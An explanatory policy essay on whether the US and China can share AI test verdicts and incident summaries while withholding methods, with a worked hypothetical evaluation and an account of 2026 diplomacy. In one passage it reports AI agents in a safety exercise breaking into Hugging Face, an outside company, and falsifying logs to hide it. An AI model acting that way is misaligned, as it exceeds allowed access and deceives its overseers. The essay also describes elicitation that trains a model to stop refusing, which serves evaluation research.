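# Sharing AI evaluation results and incident reports between rival states while withholding methods

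## What would be shared, what withheld, and what the United States and China have agreed

Sanitized sharing means passing on a finding without disclosing how it was obtained or how the system behind it works. An intelligence service does this when it warns another country of a bomb plot without revealing its informant. Similarly, two states that distrust each other could exchange the results of AI safety tests, or short accounts of accidents, while keeping their testing methods and model designs secret. The United States and China are the main case, because their companies make the world's most powerful models. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes China as slightly behind at the cutting edge. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel through which each could warn the other about serious AI incidents.

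There are roughly three views on such exchanges. Some people think they are worth having even between rivals. Others think a report gives a rival too much even after an editor has removed the sensitive details. A third group would accept only results that the receiving side can check for itself. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what a test record contains and which parts would be shared.

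### How a dangerous-capability test works

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do a particular harmful thing. The evaluators start from a threat, turn it into tasks, try to get the model's best performance on them, count the successes and compare the count with a threshold they set beforehand.

In an invented case, an American developer called Northgate has finished training a model but has not yet released it. Its evaluators worry that the model, acting alone, could break into the control network of a small water utility. They cannot test this on a real utility, so they build a task set of 40 mock networks, each with a few planted weaknesses and a simulated valve that the intruder has to open.

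The next item is elicitation, the prompting, tools and extra training used to bring out the most a model can do in a test. Developers usually train a model to refuse requests like this one, and a model that does try may give up early. So the evaluators give it a command line and scanning software, let it keep notes and try again after a failure, and briefly train it to stop refusing. The Northgate model gets into 9 of the 40 networks without these measures and 26 with them. A low score can therefore mean a weak model or inadequate elicitation, and someone who sees only the score cannot tell which.

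The score here is 26 out of 40, or 65 per cent. The verdict is that the model has crossed the threshold, which the evaluators had set at half. With only 40 tasks, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so the model's true success rate on networks of this kind could be as low as roughly 50 per cent, which is the threshold itself, or as high as roughly 80 per cent.

Under sanitized sharing, the record would come apart like this:

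| Part of the record | In the Northgate case | Sent to the rival? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Unaided break-in to a small utility's control network | Yes |
| Threshold | Succeeds at least half the time | Yes, in words |
| Verdict | Crossed | Yes |
| Score | 26 of 40, and 9 of 40 without elicitation | No |
| Test questions | The 40 mock networks and their planted weaknesses | No |
| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, retries, extra training | No |
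| Architecture and training details | Size, design, data, computing power | No |

The reasons for withholding differ from row to row. Test questions lose their value once a developer can train a model on them, and in this example attackers could also practice on them. Elicitation techniques often work on other models, including the rival's. Architecture and training details would help a competitor build a similar model. The score is less obviously sensitive, but exact scores over several years would let the other side track how fast Northgate is improving.

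### What a government could send

A verdict here means a statement that a model did or did not cross a stated threshold in a test, without scores or method. It can serve as a warning. If American officials told Beijing that a model under test could break into utility networks unaided, Chinese officials could have utilities check their defences and evaluators look for the same ability in Chinese models, though they would have to take the American claim on trust.

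An aggregated finding is a result stated for a group of models or developers without naming any of them. An example would be "Four of the nine advanced models tested in the United States this year crossed the threshold, against none last year." Such a finding can't guide an emergency response, but it gives both governments a shared picture of whether a danger is limited to one careless firm or is appearing across the industry at the same time.

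An incident summary is a short account of an AI accident, misuse or loss of control, with the sensitive fields removed. It lets others learn from the incident, as airlines learn from each other's near misses. There are already incidents to summarize. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A summary of the Hugging Face case could report that agents left their test environment, attacked an outside company and tampered with the logs, but omit the design of the exercise and the models' training. Such a summary takes time to write, so an alert sent during the incident would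 be a separate document, probably a few lines long.

All of these run into what scholars of international relations call relative gains, the worry that an exchange which helps both sides may help the rival more. If a swap of incident summaries is worth 2 points to the United States in added safety, it might be worth 5 to China because Chinese engineers also pick up a hint that saves them months of work. A government that counts only its own benefit would accept, but political scientists write the payoff for one that also minds the gap as V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is the rival's gain, and k is the weight it puts on falling behind. Here the payoff is 2 − 3k, so the deal fails once k passes two-thirds. Much of what the two governments say about AI suggests a high k. VOA reports that Trump has made clear he does not want to share the American technological lead. On 8 September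 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output, a charge that Beijing called groundless. George Chen of the Asia Group, a strategy consultancy, told Lim and Kok that China sees Washington's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem. The worry is greater because the race is close. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that the United States is ahead but that China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

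### From Geneva to Shenzhen

According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), the two governments recognized the need for formal talks on AI in November 2023 and held the first official ones in Geneva in May 2024. The results were modest. The Americans sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes as a mismatch. The mismatch may have been more about purpose than expertise, since Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* lists China's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator among the supporting participants. Beijing seems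 to have treated the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had once treated climate talks, while Washington came to discuss national security and the governance of technology.

Later in 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which looks ahead to the new round of talks, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached. The Geneva channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed, so staffing would matter for any successor too.

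Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Beijing in May 2026, but accounts of what they agreed conflict. Geopolitechs reported that China announced a new AI dialogue after the visit. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* also reports that the leaders agreed to launch intergovernmental talks. Lim and Kok, however, write that the two men discussed the idea without formalising it. Most likely, the leaders promised talks but did not set terms for them.

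Expectations for the September talks were low. Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Reuters the negotiators would probably try to agree on basic terms, such as what defines a frontier AI model. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, quoted in ThePrint, thought a channel for sharing observations about safety incidents would be an important starting point. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing body.

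On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent did not explain how this would work. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the proposal excluded chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted.

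It accepted within the week. Late on 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House published a fact sheet, quoted in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The fact sheet said the two countries had "established" a US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange to occur by November. (SI is the Trump administration's official term for what others call AI.) They had also "agreed to establish" a communication channel for SI incidents. The dialogue existed from then on, while the two sides still had to build the channel. The Chinese government confirmed the channel on 26 September, along with faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). McGuire thought these limited results might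 already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the coming leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and he repeated that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also said the American side expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The September fact sheet's lines on AI had not mentioned such an exchange. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) noted that he gave no start date for the channel and no detail on how anyone would handle an alert.

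Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The meeting was friendly, although three days earlier the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers over the objections of China's foreign and commerce ministries. In the Chinese account, given in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. The newspaper still wrote "artificial intelligence", although the White House had said in September that both sides would use the new term. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that the two sides also agreed to draw up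 an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The United States had not published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared, shortly after the talks.

The American claims about what was agreed come from spoken remarks. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what the guardrails would contain, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The promise seems at odds with his speech at the summit, in which he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he may see no conflict, since a deal between two governments is not quite global regulation. Also on 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved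 in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should never launch a major military operation on its own. This would extend the Lima understanding well beyond nuclear weapons. But VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks, and Xi's published remark about human control is much vaguer than Bessent's version.

The two governments met their November deadline for an exchange if the leaders' own meeting counts. IANS had read the date in the fact sheet as a reference to that meeting, and the leaders did meet and discuss AI. Neither the post-summit reports from KJZZ and VOA nor Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* mentions a working session where officials compared incidents or testing practices, any exchange of test results, or a date for opening the incident channel. By late November, the talks appear to have produced an unwritten understanding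 about military AI, a promise of guardrails and a Chinese call for closer coordination, but no visible progress on the alert system.

### What the agreement leaves open

The United States and China have publicly confirmed that they are in dialogue and will continue it, and have agreed that there should be a channel for incidents. They have not publicly agreed on the terms needed to make that channel usable.

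The most important gap is which incidents would warrant using the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that this was unclear in September, as was the notice each side would give, and neither government has since published an answer. Analysts who spoke to VOA offered different answers. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave damage to people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson divided the possible incidents into accidents or unexpected behaviour during research, and deliberate attacks using AI.

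These definitions would classify events differently. The Hugging Face break-in meets Triolo's description and falls within Sisson's first category, but it might well fail Chan's test of serious harm. The invented Northgate verdict fails both Triolo's and Chan's definitions because a model has only shown in a laboratory that it could break into a water utility. A channel built around incidents would have no obvious place for that warning, although, unlike a report of the Hugging Face break-in, it would arrive early enough to prevent harm.

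Public statements just before Shenzhen did not identify who would operate the line or explain what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Triolo thought the line would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps inside existing AI safety institutions, and that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. Sisson would send anything involving nuclear command systems quickly to the two leaders. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that named points of contact, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures would help establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. He thought the two sides first needed only to acknowledge that they share vulnerabilities, not to build strategic trust.

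Bessent spoke of prompt warnings, which could mean within an hour or within a week. No public text sets a deadline for a first alert or for a fuller account afterwards. The governments have also published no rule on how the recipient must protect the information it receives, and Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on this.

The channel Washington and Beijing have announced could carry alerts and perhaps, later, incident summaries. An exchange of "views on risks" could include aggregated findings if both sides agreed. No public commitment obliges either government to share a verdict. Yet Bessent expects the two sides to discuss how they test models, which would reveal more about the methods that sanitized sharing is supposed to withhold than a verdict would. How much more depends on the detail. Evaluators already know to test a model before release and to give it tools and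 several attempts, so Northgate would lose nothing by sharing that advice. The particular prompts and extra training that took its model from 9 networks to 26 would help Chinese evaluators measure their own models properly, but would also help a Chinese cyber unit get more out of those models.

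## The case for sharing results and incident summaries but not methods

People who favour sanitized sharing think the United States and China face some of the same dangers from AI, and that each could warn the other without revealing much. When Bessent proposed the incident channel in September, he called greater transparency essential for dealing with "common goals and common threats", according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*. Chinese advocates make a similar case. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026), deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote that "AI risks do not stop at national borders, and neither does effective risk management." Her example is the Hugging Face break-in, where a model from the Chinese company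 Z.ai helped contain the OpenAI agents.

She also worries that one government will mistake an accident in the other's AI for an attack, and says that "technical failures could quickly acquire geopolitical consequences". An AI system might issue a false warning or launch a cyberattack that nobody ordered, and officials who already distrust the other side would have little time to work out whether it was deliberate.

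In June 2024, Lawfare, a website on national security law, published a hotline proposal that describes a case where a short message could help. An autonomous American military system loses contact with the rest of its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell the Chinese military that whatever the system does next is unintended. The US could send this message without explaining how the system navigates or why it failed. In another example, China learns that an AI from a third country is accumulating assets on the stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. China could tell the US this without revealing anything about Chinese models, although it might want to hide how it found out.

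These cases are the best argument for sanitized sharing, because the facts that help the recipient are separate from the facts the sender wants to protect. Those two kinds of facts may be harder to separate in test results, and the advocates disagree about how much of the testing to share.

### A standing dialogue on AI incidents

One of the more developed plans comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Shortly before the September talks, Godek and Elmgren proposed a US–China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue in which officials would:

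- agree on definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents;
- routinely share information about risks, incidents and each country's own rules;
- set up procedures for notifying each other of incidents;
- consult after an incident and review what happened.

An alert would go through the notification procedure, and an incident summary would be useful in the review afterwards. A verdict such as Northgate's belongs naturally in the routine sharing.

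Godek and Elmgren model their proposed AI dialogue on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. They conclude from such precedents that the two governments can keep talking if they meet regularly, keep the subject narrow and both see some practical or strategic value in the meetings. A coordinating group under appointed representatives would run the AI dialogue, with support from military and civilian subgroups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry.

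The companies need to be there because they know more about their models than their governments do. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which governments have the power to act in a crisis but companies, universities and safety researchers have much of the knowledge. Asia Society points out that no single institution in the United States is clearly responsible for model evaluation or decisions about release. A diplomat warned about a model may not know whether the warning is serious or whom to ask. Xiao would start smaller than IAPS, with designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, and build a more formal arrangement later.

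A few months earlier, Elmgren, writing as Karson, and an IAPS colleague, Clarissa Koh, had proposed a narrower scheme in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They recommended a voluntary channel for urgent incidents, run by civilian agencies. They suggested the State Department for the American side, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has agreements with major American developers to evaluate models before release. The State Department's counterpart could be China's foreign ministry, working with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator.

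They preferred civilians because political shocks are especially likely to disrupt military contacts. Calls on the existing Defense Telephone Link also need 48 hours' notice, which is far too slow for responding to an AI system that is already attacking hospitals. The September plan does include military subgroups. By the earlier reasoning, these would stop meeting first in a political crisis, though the civilian subgroups could perhaps continue without them.

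Karson and Koh would use the channel for malfunctions, loss of control, misuse by non-state actors, theft by third parties and unintended effects across borders. They would leave out intelligence, attribution, wider disputes about AI policy and any attack clearly traceable to a state. A government will find it easier to report its own accident if doing so does not start an argument about blame. But in the first hours of a cyberattack, it may be unclear whether a state is behind it, and this is what the victim most wants to find out.

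Their definition of an incident also covers only events that endanger life or property in a way that "requires an urgent large-scale response". A model that criminals have stolen and spread around the world could well qualify, while the Hugging Face break-in might not and the Northgate verdict would not. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop at the US standards agency, defines an incident report as a formal notice to a government body and information sharing as a continuing exchange for learning and prevention, so verdicts belong under information sharing. Karson and Koh do want regular exchanges between emergencies to keep the line working, and those exchanges could carry verdicts if both governments agreed. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, Kelly, Mishra and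 Murphy (2026) also urge the two governments to get used to talking before an emergency.

Some American officials fear that China will demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. Karson and Koh reply that a government has little reason to hold out when it feels endangered itself, and they see signs that both governments now feel this way. Mythos, an Anthropic model that found previously unknown software flaws, seems to have changed the Trump administration's approach to AI risk and has also worried Chinese experts. China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Karson and Koh also return to the problem of relative gains, saying that the channel should give neither side an "asymmetric advantage". That may be hard with test results, since the country with the more advanced models will probably have more to report.

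### Which secrets could leak

IAPS researchers had addressed the fear of leaks two years earlier. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) asked what American and Chinese experts could safely discuss in unofficial dialogues (track IIs). They distinguished two risks of such talks. Proliferation means spreading knowledge of how to build AI with more offensive or dual-use capabilities. Unintended capabilities disclosure means revealing how capable a country's AI already is, against its government's wishes.

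Their answer is mostly to choose topics carefully. Experts can compare regulations, discuss how auditors should get access to models, or review published research on how AI systems deceive people, and none of this requires private technical details. Discussion becomes riskier, and often more useful, when someone describes what an unreleased model recently did.

Sharing only a verdict carries little proliferation risk. If Beijing learns that the Northgate model crossed the threshold for breaking into small water utilities, it doesn't learn how to build such a model, though it does learn something about the American capability frontier, the most that the country's best AI systems can do. Guest and Williams would not count this as unintended disclosure if Washington chose to send the warning, but the Chinese military would learn just as much from a deliberate message as from a leak. They point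 out that even news that a developer has begun testing for a particular danger could lead others to think its models might pose it. The IAPS approach therefore addresses the fear of handing over methods well, but only partly addresses the fear of revealing how far ahead one is.

RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government, recommended in *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) avoiding technical cooperation as the safer course and instead discussing subjects such as risk-management protocols and incident reporting. The reason is that much safety research also makes AI more useful. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks, for example, can also help train a model to carry them out. A developer could run a model through Northgate's 40 mock networks thousands of times and reinforce whatever it did on the successful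 runs.

RAND also considers the objection that Chinese researchers are good enough to discover most of these techniques themselves, so secrecy would only delay them. It accepts that this is partly true, but replies that a lead of even a few months could matter, particularly if progress at the top laboratories speeds up. That reply is reasonable for a new way of training models, but weaker for test methods that appear in published papers.

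The RAND commentary gives only limited support for sharing incident summaries. The cooperation on incident reporting it discusses is mainly about learning how to run a reporting scheme, which regulators could do without telling each other about any accidents. In January 2025 all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting. American officials had no settled view of how to do it, so they could learn from the Chinese experience.

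### Why methods are more sensitive than outcomes

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the most careful account of what can go wrong. They name four risks:

- The work may advance AI capabilities worldwide, including dangerous ones.
- It may advance the rival's capabilities more than one's own.
- It may expose secrets about other strategic technology. To study how AI might attack a power grid, for example, the researchers may need to know where the grid is weak.
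- It may give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

They then assess four areas of research against these risks. They judge cooperation on verification (ways to check claims about an AI system) and protocols (agreed procedures and good practice) to be less challenging than cooperation on shared infrastructure or evaluations, but add that governments should not avoid the harder areas altogether.

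Evaluations score badly partly because elicitation techniques often also work outside the test. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step". That instruction produced much better results on many tasks, and developers have since built it into some models. A rival who learned a new technique like this could use it the same day.

Suppose that a Chinese model, tested without Northgate's techniques, gets into 8 of the 40 networks. If the techniques carry over, Chinese engineers might use them to get it into 20 or so without training a better model or working out the techniques themselves. Being told only that "the model crossed the threshold" would not help them do this. Bucknall and colleagues also worry about exact measures, because a team that wants to build a dangerous capability can use the score to see which changes are helping. A verdict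 without a score is a poor guide for this because it shows only which side of the threshold one model is on, and Chinese engineers could not use it to test their own models.

This supports sharing verdicts only indirectly. Bucknall and colleagues discuss joint research on evaluations, in which scientists from both countries would develop or run tests together. They do not assess an exchange in which each government tests its own models in private and shares the results. Most of the dangers they see in evaluations come from shared techniques, test materials or access to models, so sending only a verdict would avoid them. Their paper does not settle whether the verdict itself is too sensitive to send.

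The case for incident summaries has a similar gap. Bucknall and colleagues place incident standards under protocols. Countries could agree on what counts as an AI incident, how serious it must be before someone has to report it, and who should receive which details. Bucknall and colleagues rate this kind of work as relatively safe because the parties write down what they both already know, and neither needs access to the other's AI. But a report of an actual accident is useful only if it tells the recipient something new. Their rating therefore covers setting the reporting standards, but not the risks of sending a rival reports about real incidents.

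Guest and Williams draw a different line, dividing tests by the danger they look for. They would be slower to share methods of testing for offensive capabilities, such as knowledge of how to build biological weapons, than methods of testing whether a model can escape human control. A government could clearly use a model that helps it make weapons against a rival, but it is harder to see how it could use one that ignores its orders. On this view, American experts could tell Chinese experts a good deal about how to check whether a model can copy itself onto an outside server, even if they kept Northgate's method to themselves. Sharing this would still carry some risk, because the same techniques may make an AI agent better at everything.

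### Advocates who would share some methods

Several supporters of limited exchange would share more than verdicts and summaries. Sheehan (2026), who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. He thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. He argues that each country should make its own AI safer out of self-interest, whatever the other does, and that the two should exchange selected information about new threats and about how to detect and reduce dangerous capabilities.

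Sheehan considers ways of testing for dangerous new capabilities among the most valuable things the two countries could share. He admits that testing for a capability can be close to learning how to build it. His rule of thumb is that if a technique makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. Where the details are too risky to share, the experts could discuss their general approach instead.

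The rule is sensible but incomplete, because the two percentages apply to different harms. Suppose Americans expect harm A from accidents with Chinese AI and harm M from its deliberate use against them, and each harm changes in proportion to the figure Sheehan gives. Sharing the technique then reduces the harm from accidents by 0.25A and adds 0.02M to the harm from deliberate use, so it is worth doing as long as M is less than 12.5 times A. Someone who thinks a Chinese cyberattack is a far bigger danger than a Chinese accident could accept Sheehan's numbers and still refuse to share.

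Apart from any technical benefit, Sheehan thinks regular talks could correct misperceptions without requiring trust. Officials who know nothing about the other side's tests and safeguards will assume that it is racing ahead without any. American experts cannot take a Chinese colleague's word that a laboratory tests for some danger, but Sheehan thinks a long conversation often shows whether the other side has thought hard about it. He says this builds confidence in the other side's understanding rather than in its intentions.

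MacCarthy and Schonander make a similar proposal for Brookings. They would begin with a short list of risks: help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and failures such as faulty code that could cripple critical infrastructure. The two sides would meet regularly and contact each other between meetings about anything urgent. They would not negotiate at these meetings or make concessions in return for information. But MacCarthy and Schonander call testing protocols and red teaming (having experts attack a model to find its weaknesses) a key part of the exchange, so they too would share some methods.

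Xiao also sees room for agreement on "evaluation methodologies, predeployment testing expectations, incident reporting, risk classification, and responsible release practices", and suggests a joint technical working group that meets regularly. She thinks the most promising place to start is misuse by non-state actors, since neither government wants terrorists or criminal gangs to have these tools. Experts have already done some of the groundwork. Tech Policy Press notes that Brookings published a report this year on a common understanding of such risks, following a long-running unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua.

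One reason to share only results and incident summaries is that governments are more likely to agree to it. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, warns in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that China is reluctant to offer the openness that arms control depends on, and may see ambitious American proposals as a disguised attempt to hold it back. He would begin with the easiest subjects, perhaps in a working group on one or two of them. Exchanging results requires much less openness than joint testing would, though it also achieves less.

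### What the recipient could do with a bare result

Some benefits of sharing are almost as great when methods are withheld. If the US military reports that one of its autonomous systems has malfunctioned and that it did not order an attack, a Chinese commander who believes the report has what he needs to hold fire. However, a state that had attacked on purpose would send the same message. More technical detail might make the message more convincing, but there may be no time to send it.

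A finding that a model has crossed a threshold is also useful without the method. If Northgate's model broke into the mock utilities, it can break into similar networks, however its evaluators got it to do so. Checking the defences of Chinese utilities would cost little even if the warning were exaggerated.

A finding that a model did not cross the threshold is harder to rely on without the methods behind it. If Northgate's evaluators had skipped elicitation, they would have sent Beijing an honest but badly misleading reassurance, and Beijing could not have known. Sanitized sharing is therefore much better suited to warnings than to reassurances, and a government that wants to reassure its rival that its models are safe will have to say more about how it knows.

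Aggregated findings have this weakness too. A finding that four of nine models crossed a threshold means little beside a Chinese figure of two out of ten if the Chinese evaluators used a different threshold or tried less hard. Common definitions, the first item on the IAPS list, would address the difference in thresholds. The two sides could also agree on a minimum standard of effort without exchanging prompts, for instance by requiring evaluators to give the model tools, allow retries and train it to stop refusing.

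Xiao includes notification of AI vulnerabilities among the subjects for closer cooperation, but repairing a flaw takes more than a summary, because engineers need to know where the flaw is. Its location is then the sensitive fact, rather than the model's design or the evaluators' technique. If an American model finds a hole in software that both countries use, telling Beijing would let Chinese utilities fix it, but would also let Chinese hackers exploit it against anyone who had not yet fixed it. Washington could give the software's maker time to issue a fix before telling Beijing, although Chinese utilities would remain exposed in the meantime.

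The better testing in both countries that Sheehan values so highly depends on information that strict sanitized sharing removes. A Chinese team that hears only that Northgate's model crossed the threshold knows to test for the same thing, but not why its own model, which gets into 8 networks, might be capable of getting into 20. If the team gets the test wrong, it may release a model that can break into water utilities in either country.

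## The case that even a summary gives a rival too much

Opponents of sharing worry about a Chinese team that hears the Northgate model crossed the threshold for breaking into water utilities, concludes that such a model is feasible, and starts building one. Withholding the method does not prevent this, because the team is acting on the news that somebody succeeded.

Trump came close to this view on 26 September 2026, the day after the White House announced the incident channel. "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," he told reporters, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Earlier that month he had said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*. On 29 September he added that working with Xi on governing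 AI would damage American firms, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. People who want more regulation can also fear losing the lead. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development on safety grounds in September, but wrote in the same essay that "a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger", according to Lim and Kok.

Trump was talking about joint work on AI, and presumably saw no conflict with a warning line his officials had just agreed to set up. But his reasoning also applies to test results. If American models are ahead, Beijing will often learn that an American model has an ability before any Chinese model has it. When a Chinese model crosses the same threshold, Washington might hear about it months after American evaluators saw the ability in their own models. The United States would be giving China new information in exchange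 for what it already knew. Incident reports are less one-sided, since a weaker model can still escape or fall into criminal hands, and American officials would want to hear about it.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, objects to the talks themselves. In Semafor's *Debatable*, published after Trump's visit to Beijing in May, he doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and saw a "likelihood that it would involve intellectual property theft". His worry has more force for the exchange of testing practices that Bessent described in November, which would bring experts from the two countries together, than for a one-line verdict, which contains little to steal. But the Republican James Lankford supported the talks, and the Democrat Andy Kim was open to them. In September Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on how companies develop, test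 and use advanced models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

Chinese officials also have reasons to be wary, though they do not seem to have applied them publicly to incident reports. Beijing has objected to measures that could stop it catching up, as Lim and Kok note, and its own reports might help Washington design such measures. If Chinese evaluators reported three years running that no Chinese model could break into water utilities, American officials would learn roughly how far behind China was. If Beijing reported that a model had escaped its developer's control, Washington could cite this as a reason to restrict the developer. Bessent's September proposal excluded export controls, so it offered no protection against such restrictions. An aggregated finding would at least omit the developer's name.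 When an incident has already reached American networks, Washington will probably investigate anyway, so Beijing gives away less by reporting it.

### What a rival learns from a success

A laboratory usually has more ideas than it can pay for. Suppose that a Chinese cyber unit is considering building a model that can break into utility networks unaided. The project would cost 30 points and success would be worth 100. The unit's engineers give it a 20 per cent chance of working, so the expected return is 20, which is less than the cost, and the unit doesn't pursue it. Then Washington shares the Northgate verdict. The engineers now know that somebody has built such a model, so they raise their estimate to 70 per cent. The expected return is now 70, and the unit goes ahead.

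Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that leaked test results can guide competitors or malicious actors towards research "they wouldn't have considered promising". An aggregated finding could guide a rival more than a single verdict would. If four of nine American models crossed the threshold, the Chinese engineers have better evidence that they could do it too, because the success was not a fluke or one company's special trick.

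The harm depends on what the engineers believed beforehand. If they had already given the project a 60 per cent chance of success, the unit would have funded it without help from Washington. So to judge past cases, we need to know what the follower already believed and what it received besides the news of success.

The best-known example is the official account of the atomic bomb project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), usually called the Smyth Report. The US Army released about 1,000 copies a few days after the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945. The report has chapters on producing plutonium and on two ways of separating the isotopes of uranium. It left out much of the engineering, but critics at the time thought the danger lay in the overall picture, because anyone who set out to build a bomb would work out the details along the way. Soviet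 translators soon produced a careful Russian edition. The American physicist Arnold Kramish, who reviewed it in 1948, noticed that they had compared editions of the report and spotted the changes.

Soviet physicists seem to have been convinced that a bomb was worth pursuing long before the first American test or the Smyth report. According to Time, the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up a uranium committee in April 1940, the German invasion stopped the work the following year, and physicists resumed it on a laboratory scale after Stalingrad. The bigger change after Hiroshima was political. On 20 August 1945 Stalin created a special committee to build the bomb, under Lavrenty Beria, the head of the NKVD, the Soviet interior ministry. Proof of success may matter more to the people who decide how much to spend than to scientists, who are often already convinced.

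Spies also gave the Soviet programme details of the American plutonium bomb, which the first Soviet bomb closely copied, so nobody can say how much time Hiroshima or the Smyth Report saved. The hydrogen bomb is a clearer example of partial knowledge. Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root* says that Soviet intelligence learned about the special properties of tritium, a form of hydrogen, more than three years before anyone published them, but did not learn how to build the bomb. The American design it had heard about, the "classical Super", later turned out not to work. The Soviets knew what the Americans were trying to do but not whether it had succeeded, and the result alone would have told them.

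American officials were bad at judging how long their nuclear lead would last. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, predictions in 1945 ranged from two years to never. A history published by the CIA recounts that an intelligence report of 24 August 1949 still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviets tested one five days later. Officials today will probably find it just as hard to estimate how many months of their lead they give away by sharing a verdict. Some will take that as a reason to send nothing, but the same history suggests that secrecy may delay a rival less than they expect.

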